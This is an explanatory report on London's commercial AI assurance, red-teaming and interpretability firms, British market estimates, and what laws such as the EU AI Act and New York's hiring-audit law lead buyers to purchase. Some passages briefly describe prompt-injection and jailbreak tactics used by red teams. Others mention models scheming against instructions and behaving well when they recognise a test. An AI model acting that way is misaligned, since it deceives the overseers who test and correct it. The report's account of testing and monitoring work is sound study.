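# London's commercial AI assurance, interpretability and red-teaming companies, and whether their market pays for safety research

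## What AI assurance is and which London companies sell it

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy and works as intended. For example, a bank that buys software to screen loan applications may want evidence that the software treats applicants fairly and that nobody can trick it into approving a fraudulent application. Several hundred firms in Britain, about half or more of them in London, sell that kind of evidence or the tools for gathering it. Holistic AI, Advai, Mindgard, Leap Labs and Prolific all work in or near this trade. Their services are relevant to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, but it is much less clear that their customers pay for new safety research rather than paperwork for regulators or repairs to one particular system.

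The developer of an AI system can check it, and so can the organisation that uses it. Third-party assurance is checking by an organisation that neither built nor deploys the system, much as an outside auditor checks accounts prepared by a company's own bookkeepers. The vocabulary is unsettled. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, treats "AI auditing" and "AI assessment" as other names for assurance, while the US standards institute NIST uses the term "AI risk management".

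### Advice and process tools, and tools that test

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024), the first official survey of the British market, sorts what suppliers sell into two groups. One group is advice and process, which includes consulting, training and procedural tools that help a customer decide what to check and how. For example, if a retailer's departments have each bought their own AI tools and nobody at head office could name them all, a consultant would start by listing the tools, then grade them by how much harm a mistake could do and record who approves changes. A governance platform is software for the same job. It lists an organisation's AI systems, scores their risks and keeps the records that rules or policies require. Much of this work doesn't require running the AI systems.

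The other group is technical tools for assessing the system. The tester typically gives the system inputs, compares its outputs with the right answers, and reports how often and in which circumstances it fails. Imperial College London used the same division in a January 2026 paper on defence and security, and added that such tools may assess a system legally or ethically as well as technically. A company may do well in one group and badly in the other, for example by keeping complete records on a system that fails.

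The access a customer gives a tester limits how deep a test can go. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a range from "white box" access to the model's inner workings down to access to documents alone. Suppliers told the department they often struggle to get the access they need, partly because customers worry about commercial secrets.

Buyers have few external marks of quality to rely on. In September 2025 DSIT found that none of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. It also cited a World Privacy Forum review, which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used measures that could themselves lead to harm. DSIT plans to build a profession first and leave certifying methods and firms until later. A consortium to build the profession started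 in June 2026, chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Its first tasks include writing a voluntary code of ethics and listing the skills that assurers need.

### Robustness, red-teaming and interpretability

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately manipulated. For example, a supermarket till that recognises fruit by camera may name every apple correctly in the laboratory but misidentify apples in a fogged-up plastic bag, or a dragon fruit, which its makers never showed it. A shopper could also manipulate it with a sticker that makes avocados ring up as onions. To measure robustness to noise, a tester takes pictures with known answers, gradually blurs or darkens them, and records when accuracy begins to drop. To measure robustness to manipulation,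 the tester looks for the worst case by taking a picture *x* that the system labels correctly and finding the smallest change *d* that makes it label *x* + *d* incorrectly. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. If a tiny *d* is enough, an attacker can fool the system even if its average score is high.

Red-teaming is attacking a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. To test a customer-service chatbot, the attackers first agree with the owner on what would count as a breach, such as disclosing another customer's address. They then try to cause one, perhaps by presenting the request as a game or hiding instructions in a document that the chatbot will read. The owner repairs the weaknesses they find, and the team tries again because a repair can miss a similar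 route or open a new one. Software can generate and send these attacks in bulk, which makes repeated testing cheap. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that this team did not find a way in with the time it had. Many possible buyers are still unfamiliar with the practice. In the industry survey for DSIT, 35% knew of red-teaming, compared with 98% who knew of risk assessments.

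Interpretability covers methods for explaining what a trained model has learned and why it gives a particular output. A model can reach right answers through shortcuts. For example, a system that looks for skin cancer in photographs might learn to treat a ruler next to a mole as a sign of cancer, because doctors measure the moles that worry them. Researchers can check for this by covering parts of a photograph in turn and seeing when the answer changes. They can also have an algorithm generate the image that the model scores highest for cancer, and look for a ruler in it. A third method is to trace which units inside the network respond to which features, which requires white-box access. Any explanation these methods produce is a hypothesis that needs its own test, such as removing the rulers from the photographs and seeing whether the diagnoses change.

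Some checks have no predefined correct answer. People have to judge whether a chatbot's reply is helpful or insulting, for example, so developers and testers also need participants whose answers they can rely on, and some companies specialise in recruiting them.

### How many firms, and how much they earn

The economic consultancy Frontier Economics estimated for DSIT that 524 firms supply AI assurance in the UK, with about 12,572 staff and £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA). These estimates leave out charities, universities and research institutes. GVA is the value of what a business produces minus the goods and services it buys to produce it, so it is smaller than turnover. For scale, the whole British cybersecurity industry contributed nearly £4 billion in 2019, according to an earlier UK government roadmap.

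Only 84 of the 524 firms are specialised assurance companies, meaning that assurance is part of their core offering. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms with other lines of business, and 33 are in-house adopters, which use AI. Specialised firms and AI developers together employ 96% of the workforce, which leaves roughly 500 people across the other 215 firms, or between two and three each. Assurance can hardly be more than a sideline for many of these firms. The total also includes a great deal of assurance by companies that build AI themselves. According to the 2025 roadmap, independent third-party firms are "a relatively small portion" of the market.

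London has between 47% and 69% of the suppliers, or roughly 250 to 360 firms. DSIT calls this a majority, although the low end of the range falls just short of one. Other regions have far smaller shares. Even the highest estimates give Scotland only 11%, and the North West and the South East 12% each.

The department compared its 84 specialised companies with 17 in the government's "2023 AI Sector Study" and concluded that this part of the market had grown significantly in two years. The comparison is shaky. DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023* (2024) reports 29 dedicated assurance companies and 20 diversified ones. The 17 more likely comes from the government's first *Artificial Intelligence sector study*, which was published in March 2023 and described the sector in 2022. Its nearest category was "ethics, trust and fairness", which the next edition renamed "AI assurance".

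A notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement site, records a contract with Frontier Economics, apparently for this market study, that ran from 29 November 2023 to 22 March 2024. Perspective Economics, the consultancy that leads the sector studies, began work on its 2023 edition in February 2024. So two teams working for the same department at nearly the same time found 84 and 29 companies of what sounds like the same kind. Much of the rise from 17 to 84 probably comes from a change in who counted and how.

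The two studies differ even more on economic value. DSIT estimates that all 49 of its assurance firms employ 800 staff and generate £68 million of GVA, about a fifteenth of the £1.01 billion in the Frontier Economics study. DSIT's 29 dedicated firms account for £11 million, while Frontier Economics' 84 specialised firms account for £360 million, about eleven times as much per firm. This may be partly because the Frontier Economics study used a language model to label companies by what they appear to do, under a scheme that included AI governance and AI safety as well as AI assurance. The use of GVA may also contribute, since it turns small or negative when a young company spends investors' money faster than it earns. The £1.01 billion is therefore a generous estimate of a loosely defined activity, and a poor guide to the income of specialist start-ups.

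The 2025 roadmap gives another figure, "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms", and attributes it to the November 2024 analysis. The main text of that analysis has no such figure, and the roadmap's own foreword repeats the 524. DSIT does not explain the 161. "UK-based" suggests a narrower group than all firms that supply the British market, perhaps one without the British arms of foreign companies, but that is a guess. The 161 cannot mean that the 84 had nearly doubled in a year, because both figures are supposed to come from the same research.

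The forecast for 2035 similarly went from £6.53 billion, published in 2024, to £18.8 billion, published in 2025, but the two figures rest on different assumptions. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* forecasts £6.53 billion if the market keeps growing about as fast as in the previous five years, even with many of its present obstacles still in place. That requires growth of 18% to 19% a year from £1.01 billion in 2024. The roadmap's £18.8 billion requires growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. It holds only "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", on the reasoning that demand for assurance follows demand for AI. DSIT shows no calculation for the higher figure, so it is hard to treat it as more than an ambition. The trade association techUK (2024) also muddled the conditions, writing that the market could pass £6.5 billion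 "if market barriers are addressed", which is stricter than what Frontier Economics assumed.

The department appears not to have counted assurance suppliers again since. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) found 5,862 AI companies, up from 3,713 a year earlier, and the series now extends to 2025. Those totals cover the whole AI industry, so they don't show how many firms sell assurance.

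### The five companies

The five companies sell quite different things, and they came out of different places.

| Company | Founded | Origin | Headquarters | Product | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic AI | 2020 | Researchers at University College London | London; the United States in some sources | Governance platform | Large companies |
| Advai | 2020 | Independent start-up | London | Robustness testing | British government and defence |
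| Mindgard | 2022 | Lancaster University | London and Boston | Automated red-teaming | Corporate security teams |
| Leap Labs | 2023 | Start-up of an interpretability researcher | London | Interpretability software, more recently for finding patterns in scientific data | Research teams in science and industry |
| Prolific | 2014 | Doctoral students, in Oxford | London | Recruitment of people for online studies and AI evaluation | University researchers and AI developers |

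Holistic AI mainly sells advice and process tools, although its software also runs tests. Advai and Mindgard sell technical testing. techUK names Advai and Holistic AI as members in the British assurance market. Leap Labs and Prolific are only partly in this market. Leap Labs works on interpretability, which can help check whether a model is trustworthy, but a customer may equally want to use it to learn about the model's training data, which isn't assurance. Prolific supplies the people for evaluations, while its customers design the studies and draw the conclusions.

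Advai is the clearest example of a London company. Leap Labs and Prolific also have their headquarters in the city, though Prolific started in Oxford. Mindgard is only partly a London company. It is a university spin-out, formed to commercialise research from Lancaster, in the north-west of England. The 2023 sector study lists a "Mindguard", almost certainly the same firm misspelt, among examples of new AI companies outside London and the South East. Mindgard has since added a headquarters in Boston. Holistic AI grew out of a London university and still has a London base, but some sources place its head office in the United States, so it is safer to call it a company of London origin.

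## Three views of what this market pays for

People who follow the AI assurance trade disagree about which of three things its customers mostly pay for. If a bank hires a company to attack its customer-service chatbot, the company might find and publish a new kind of weakness, which would help others protect more powerful systems. It might write a report that the bank files in case a regulator asks. Or it might give the bank's engineers a list of faults to fix, most of them familiar.

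The research view is that sales can pay for safety research, meaning work that produces new, shareable knowledge about making advanced AI systems safe or checking that they are. The compliance view is that most of the money goes to compliance work, which is done to show that a system or organisation meets a law, standard or policy. The applied-work view is that customers mainly buy applied security and reliability work, which uses known or adapted methods to find and fix faults in their systems.

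### Sales can pay for safety research

Marius Hobbhahn makes the fullest case for the research view. He runs Apollo Research, which has a London office and tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) for deceptive behaviour. In *The case for AGI safety products*, he proposes selling profitable tools that also make future systems safer. The future systems he has in mind can run research projects that would take a human expert six months or more. His list of tools includes automated red-teaming, interpretability tools and software that monitors AI agents, so it overlaps a good deal with what London companies sell. The founder of Leap Labs made a similar case for interpretability.

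The simplest argument is that companies have better access to money than non-profits. In BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups*, Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes point out that non-profits depend on a handful of grantmakers whose priorities can change, while a company that loses one investor can look for another. They put venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025, and compare the $180 million that one start-up, Flapping Airplanes, raised in a single round to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. Luthien, an American safety organisation, gave up non-profit status partly because "Grant cycles move slower than the market we're trying to shape". Hobbhahn expects that automated safety research could use $10 million to $100 million of computing in 2026 or 2027, and guesses that investors would supply that money faster than donors.

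These figures measure investment, though, not revenue. A start-up without sales depends on its next funding round much as a charity depends on its next grant. Revenue is a more lasting source of funding than grants only once customers pay enough to cover the company's costs.

Supporters expect those customers to come because unsafe AI is expensive. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* argues that companies respond to lawsuits, fines and nervous investors far more than to ethics. Supporters usually cite cybersecurity as the precedent, which Geoff Ralston values at $300 billion in *How profits can drive AI safety*. Hobbhahn puts IT security at 5–10% of the IT market and thinks AI safety could plausibly take a similar share. But companies buy cybersecurity because attackers regularly steal from them, and they have much less experience of losses from an AI system that deliberately works against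 its owner.

A second argument is that customers give better feedback than grantmakers. Mawby and Landes write that "revenue is a reality check". A researcher on grants can spend years on the wrong problem if the funders stay persuaded, while a company finds out fairly quickly if nobody wants its product. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, by the consultancy AE Studio, similarly advises founders to pick a small part of the problem and judge their progress by what customers think. But a customer can be happy with a test that misses the danger, and AE Studio concedes in a footnote that its approach grounds founders in society's perception of reality rather than in reality itself.

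Sales also give a company access to real systems. A company whose monitor runs on thousands of coding agents at work will see failures that nobody thought to stage in a laboratory. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* describes a monitoring team, half research and half product, that uses feedback from customers' deployments to improve its methods. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay pointed out that the most instructive failures may contain a customer's proprietary code, so the company could learn from them but might not be free to publish them.

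Mawby and Landes accept that companies have reasons to keep findings secret, but they argue that the research might not exist at all without the company, and that firms sometimes share, as Volvo did when it gave away its patent on the three-point seatbelt. That is a fair reply if the aim is safer products. But research that stays inside one company adds nothing to shared knowledge, so it doesn't count as safety research in the sense used here.

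Critics worry more about what happens to the company itself. An adviser on AI safety careers warns in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org* that for-profits "massively distort your incentives". Donors usually want to improve the world, even if they misjudge how, but customers want to solve their own problems. Apollo's staff wrote in a comment on *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* that a company may build a product only to subsidise its safety research, then find that the product needs its best people.

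Apollo has since taken the risk. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It set up a separate product team and reserved board seats for independent directors who are allowed to put the mission first. Investors financed the product work, and donors were to keep funding part of its governance work and some of its research. So Apollo, which argues most carefully for the research view, was not yet relying on sales to pay for its research.

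Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) made the British version of the case in *Assuring growth*. Both were researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They named Mindgard, Advai and Holistic AI among the start-ups that gave the country a head start, and cited a forecast that the world market for AI assurance technology could reach $276 billion by 2030. If Britain's share matched its share of the cybersecurity market, about 8.5%, its companies would earn almost $24 billion (£18 billion) a year. The forecast comes from Juniper Ventures, an investment firm that has since put money into Apollo. It starts from $1.6 billion in 2023, so the market would have to more than double every year for seven years. The forecast also includes technologies that hardly exist yet.

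The same briefing warns that demand for some of these technologies is "presently weak", and asks the government for £10 million in seed grants and £50 million in prizes and similar rewards. This is an argument for creating a market, not evidence that customers already pay for research. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways also expect much of the demand to come from legal requirements, and customers who buy to comply with the law may want something other than research.

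### Buyers want evidence of compliance

An organisation that commissions an audit only because a rule requires it has little reason to pay for a thorough one. If the auditor finds serious faults, the client faces expensive repairs and may hire a more lenient auditor next year.

The best evidence that this happens comes from pollution control in India, where industrial plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year field experiment there. Under this system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. The researchers also tested a reform. According to a later account, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019), they randomly assigned auditors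 to one group of plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The reform changed who chose the auditor as well as who paid, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the fee. AI auditors may also be harder to catch than pollution auditors, because anyone can remeasure a chimney's emissions but people often disagree about what an AI audit should measure.

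*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also warns that when auditors compete for contracts from the AI companies they evaluate, auditing may decline into "rubber stamping", as financial auditing did before the 2008 crisis. It suggests that insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay the auditors instead, but finds too little evidence to recommend one of these options. Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI companies' models, so they have experienced this pressure themselves and have a stake in the solution.

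The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* defines "audit-washing" as an inadequate audit that gives false assurance and so covers for harmful or illegal practices. One example is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. It suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several Google services during the same period. Such assessments check whether a company meets its own goals, which is easier than meeting a standard set by someone else. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) considers external audits better than internal ones, but only where credible standards exist. Britain had no accredited certificates in AI assurance in September 2025, so buyers there could not easily tell a rigorous audit from a lenient one.

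For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers use AI. Participants described compliance processes that focused largely on maintaining documents and less on their quality. Some companies tied bonuses to certification, and some auditors discussed their findings with the client before writing the official report. But part of this testimony concerned ISO 27001, an older standard for information security, and only two participants raised financial pressure on auditors to sign off. Eight complained of a lack of tools for assessing AI, which suggests that some buyers would like technical tests if they were available.

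*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) similarly describes compliance evidence as risk registers, slide decks and hand-written reports with no connection to the code that trains the model. It proposes software that produces the evidence automatically during training, which the researchers tried on a credit-scoring model and a medical imaging system. If such software catches on, buyers would start spending their compliance budgets on tests as well as documents, so a buyer's motive doesn't determine what work the supplier does.

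A law also doesn't guarantee that anyone buys assurance. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found only around 20 employers that had completed and published one. Others may have kept theirs private, but *Auditing Work* (2024), an academic paper on the same law, also concluded that the audit regime had failed. Where no law applies, the motive may be weaker still. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which tested an assurance framework, found that organisations currently lack incentives to undergo assurance. The compliance view is most convincing where somebody enforces the rule, or where a large customer refuses to buy without proof.

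### When a safety score measures general ability

A test run honestly can still measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting improvements in an AI model's general ability as progress on safety. They checked which safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) allow this.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put the scores in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and converted every column to the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighting of the tests, PC₁, along which the models differed most. The capability score of model *i* is its row of *B* multiplied by those weights, or (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation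 between models. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score, where 100% means the rankings are identical and zero means they are unrelated.

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Among the robustness tests, fixed sets of difficult examples mostly tracked general ability, with a correlation of 81.5% for a language test called ANLI and 97.9% for ImageNet-A, a set of hard photographs. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, had correlations between −28% and −43%, so more capable models tended to resist them somewhat less well. Correlations for three bias benchmarks ranged from −37% to 33%. On this evidence, active attacks reveal something that a general ability score misses, but that score may already capture what a fixed robustness test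 measures.

That matters to anyone who wants to know whether a product advances safety research. However, the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good. Most customers have less reason to care. A supermarket whose till can't recognise a dragon fruit can buy a more capable model, and it has no reason to mind that the same improvement would have happened anyway.

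### Customers pay for security and reliability

The supermarket gets something useful for its money. On the applied-work view, such work is typical of the market but has little bearing on misaligned advanced AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue aims their makers didn't intend. The people who express this worry most clearly often favour for-profit safety work. Hobbhahn describes a start-up that builds safety tools for the leading AI developers, finds that they are too small a market, and gets "pulled sideways" into products for ordinary companies. A commenter on his essay, who was also thinking of building safety monitors, feared that they might really be "things that make AI more reliable for using in a commercial context". The commenter's test was whether an AI developer that cared about safety only as a source of profit would build the same thing, in which case the start-up would add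 little.

One reason to expect a gap is technical. A red team attacking a bank's chatbot is trying to protect it from outsiders, whereas a misaligned AI may itself be the threat, and may behave well whenever it recognises a test. Hobbhahn agrees that the problems with large commercial demand mostly don't overlap with those specific to advanced AI. Ralston runs a fund that invests in for-profit safety companies, but he too writes that threats from misaligned systems are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions" and calls for public investment and continued research.

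Demand seems to have the same effect. One reader of the BlueDot essay advised founders to enter the market through security, because companies already fear attacks on their AI and pay for protection. Brundage and colleagues note that conventional security audits are mature and widespread, while assessments of weaknesses specific to AI are far less developed. They estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier models, most of them in non-profits and government institutes. At the start of 2026, then, donors and governments still paid for most of this testing.

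Another critic, in the comments on *AI safety needs startups*, suspects that reliability work may do harm by removing mistakes that would otherwise slow AI's deployment. The reply was that money and national security drive the race between developers, and that fewer mistakes would change it very little.

The main defence of commercial work is that handling present failures is good practice for handling later ones. Hobbhahn expects the first systems able to automate AI research to resemble today's, so current tools for testing and monitoring should carry over. Some protections hardly depend on the type of model. For example, access controls that stop a dishonest employee from copying files would also restrict a misaligned AI agent. Ordinary failures are also frequent, so a company can improve a monitor much faster than if it had to wait for rare and dangerous ones. The gap between ordinary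 and dangerous failures may also be narrowing. Since late 2024 researchers have observed what Hobbhahn calls "baby versions" of failures that theorists had predicted, such as models scheming against their instructions.

AE Studio gives three replies to the worry that customer-led methods won't work on stronger models. A method may still improve on what developers use now. If it breaks down as models improve, researchers can probably detect the breakdown and use it as evidence that would persuade more people than theory does. And with enough reworking, a method that fails on stronger models might be made to work. *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* likewise predicts that start-ups which begin with short-term problems will be well placed to tackle long-term ones.

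How far any of this transfers is still unclear. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most promising case but says nobody has yet verified it in practice. He also says that building products distracts more than it helps if too little transfers. AE Studio's point about detecting breakdowns has a weakness, because if a model behaves well in tests, the breakdown could stay hidden until somebody relies on the model.

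### Why the views can fit different firms

The three views are partly about different things. The compliance view is about why the buyer pays, the applied-work view is about what the work consists of, and the research view is about what the supplier does with the money and knowledge it gains. A single contract can therefore fit all three. The bank may order attacks on its chatbot because a regulator expects them, the red team may find the faults with known methods, and the red-teaming company may spend part of its fee on a paper about a new kind of attack.

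The three views conflict over how much of the money goes to each purpose, which probably varies with what a company sells and to whom. A governance platform produces records, so compliance is the natural reason to buy one. A corporate security team wants to know how an attacker could get in and how to stop it. An AI developer may pay to learn something new about how its models behave, which gives the supplier a better chance of doing research, provided the contract allows publication. A conclusion about the average firm could therefore be wrong for most firms.

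### Four questions that separate the views

Four questions help to place a particular company. The table gives the answers that would favour each view.

| Question | Research view | Compliance view | Applied-work view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the products measure? | Behaviour that matters in advanced systems and that general ability doesn't predict | Whether the required records, policies and controls exist | How often one customer's system fails, or which known attacks break it |
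| Who pays? | AI developers and research bodies that want new knowledge | Legal, risk and compliance departments | Security, engineering and operations teams |
| What does the law require? | Tests of advanced models for which nobody yet has a good method | Documents and certificates, with sales that follow legal deadlines | Little that explains the sales, or working protection against known faults |
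| Do safety researchers see and use the results? | Outside researchers use the company's methods, data or findings | Reports go to the client and perhaps a regulator | Findings go to the client's engineers |

A product's output is stronger evidence of what it measures than its description is. Two companies may both advertise "robustness" when one runs a fixed set of examples and the other searches for new attacks. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that these two methods can measure quite different things.

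Judging what the market pays for requires separating customers' money from investors' money. Good research from a company that relies on venture capital is evidence of patient investors, but little evidence of what customers will pay for. Government contracts need similar care, because a ministry may be buying a finished tool or funding its development. A list of famous customers doesn't settle the question either, because it rarely shows which department signed the contract or how much it spent.

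The timing of sales can help show whether customers are buying compliance. If orders rise as a deadline approaches and fall when legislators postpone it, they probably are. Steady sales where no law applies count against the compliance view, unless the customers' own clients or insurers demand the same proof. The wording of the law matters too. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways cite Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, document incidents and secure the systems. A supplier could meet such a duty with original research, routine testing or a well-kept file.

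Publication is the hardest test for the research view. Papers can serve as advertising, and the founders of a university spin-out may have written their best ones before the company had customers. Use by outside researchers is stronger evidence, for instance when a safety team with no business ties to the company adopts its method or builds on its data. A lack of publications is harder to interpret, because confidentiality clauses can prevent a company from publishing both original and routine work.

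## What laws and customers' worries lead organisations to buy

For its 2024 study of the British market, DSIT had the consultancy DG Cities survey 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Some 94% knew of compliance audits and only 35% knew of red-teaming, but this gap is weak evidence that buyers think of assurance as compliance work. Performance testing, which is technical, was as well known as compliance audits. Far fewer leaders knew of bias audits (62%), which New York City requires, or conformity assessments (61%), which the EU's AI Act requires. The leaders may have recognised the terms that businesses were using long before AI.

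Only 44% of the firms surveyed said they felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems comply with existing British regulations. Some of the other 56% may become customers for assurance, but others may hire a lawyer instead or do nothing until a regulator writes to them. 43% of firms also said they had a limited understanding of both British and foreign rules, and testing an AI system doesn't help a manager who doesn't know which rules apply to it.

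The economic analysis for the same study found that most users of assurance currently seek it to limit risks to their reputation. A retailer that fears headlines about an insulting chatbot may pay a red team to find the insults first, or buy a certificate it can point to afterwards. A certificate might appeal because members of the public in DSIT's focus groups judged whether to trust a technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks, and didn't always want to know how the assurance worked.

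None of this evidence measures spending. That would require budgets and contracts showing which department paid, what it received and whether it renewed. DSIT's closest figure is an estimated gap of £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion between what suppliers earn and what customers might spend. DSIT also reports that specialised firms' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. Companies in these industries are used to inspectors and auditors, which fits the compliance view, but they also have a lot to lose from a faulty system.

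Other businesses may be starting to ask for assurance. In June 2026 techUK wrote that investors were requiring evidence of it before investing, that insurers were considering it in their coverage decisions, and that procurement teams were beginning to write AI governance into contracts. techUK gave no figures, and it represents companies that sell assurance. Tim Gordon, co-founder of the consultancy Best Practice AI, was more doubtful in *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), published by the accountants' professional body, ICAEW. He said that companies without AI assurance could still get insured, and that more assurers were probably working out what to do than providing assurance.

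### The EU AI Act and self-assessment

Gordon called the AI Act the "main game in town" for British demand. A British company that uses AI has to comply to do business in the EU. He had also heard large American banks say they would need to apply the Act worldwide.

The AI Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples, so a bank's tool for screening loan applicants would normally count. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy and robustness. It also needs written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products (a quality management system).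 Before selling the system, it must complete a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the requirements. The organisation that uses the system has lighter duties, which the digital rights group Access Now summarises as correct use, human oversight, monitoring and, in some cases, openness towards the people affected.

Most of the listed uses don't require an outside auditor for the conformity assessment. The table combines the rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page with the dates in force in December 2026. A "notified body" is an independent assessor that a government has approved to do these assessments.

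| Type of system | Example | Duties apply from | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | Identifying faces at a distance | 2 December 2027 | The provider, if it fully applies the official European standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Other listed uses | CV sorting, credit scoring, exam marking | 2 December 2027 | The provider alone |
| AI inside regulated products | Robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 | Whoever assesses the product under existing safety law, which may be a notified body |

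Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out three steps for a self-assessment. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies, and then verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. These steps are a review of records, but the records should contain test results, since a provider can't honestly report a level of robustness that it never measured. The Act therefore gives companies a reason to buy governance software and advice, and some reason to buy technical tests, but it gives most of them no legal reason to pay for an independent opinion.

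Delays in writing the standards could make biometrics an exception. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. If the others aren't ready by December 2027, makers of biometric systems will have to be assessed by a notified body. British firms would gain little, since the Act reserves that role for bodies set up in a member state or in a country with an agreement with the EU. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other listed uses if self-assessment works badly and there are enough notified bodies. These details may be slightly out of date, because the EU amended Article 43 in 2026 and the Commission's page still showed the older text.

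The same amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for the listed uses, which were due to begin on 2 August, by 16 months, as the National Law Review reports. It also postponed the duties for systems inside regulated products by a year. One official reason was that the standards weren't ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has gained time without fixing a law that demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, customers will still need the compliance work, but later.

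For a small supplier, a 16-month delay in an order may be as bad as losing it. The delay also makes it possible to check whether sales follow legal deadlines. If they do, orders from customers preparing for August 2026 should have weakened after the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, although some customers may have preferred to prepare early.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

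New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an outside auditor check them every year. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the audit must look for differences in how the tool treats people by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and still comply, though it might then worry about a discrimination lawsuit.

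Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes a study with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, counts only the 267 employers with open jobs in New York. Of these, 14 (5%) had posted an audit report and 12 (4%) a notice.

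*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search, from July 2023 to early November 2024, that found 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, often with some automation.

The others may not all have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. If an employer decides that its recruiters only glance at the score, it doesn't need an audit. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report is ignoring the law or is exempt from it. Other employers responded to the law by giving up the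 tools, so they didn't need to buy an audit either. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some had done so even though nobody was enforcing the law.

The resulting market is tiny. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors behind the 44 reports. Holistic AI, one of the two busiest, produced a fifth of them. Even at $50,000 each, a price chosen only for illustration, the reports would have cost a total of $2.2 million over 16 months. Repeat business was also uncertain, since the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

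The law also allows fairly undemanding audits, from which an auditor may learn little about how a particular employer's tool treats people. Most of the reports used data from real applicants, but 16% used test data, which in at least one case meant scores from a random number generator. An employer may also rely on an audit that pools several companies' data, even if little or none of it is the employer's own.

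In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

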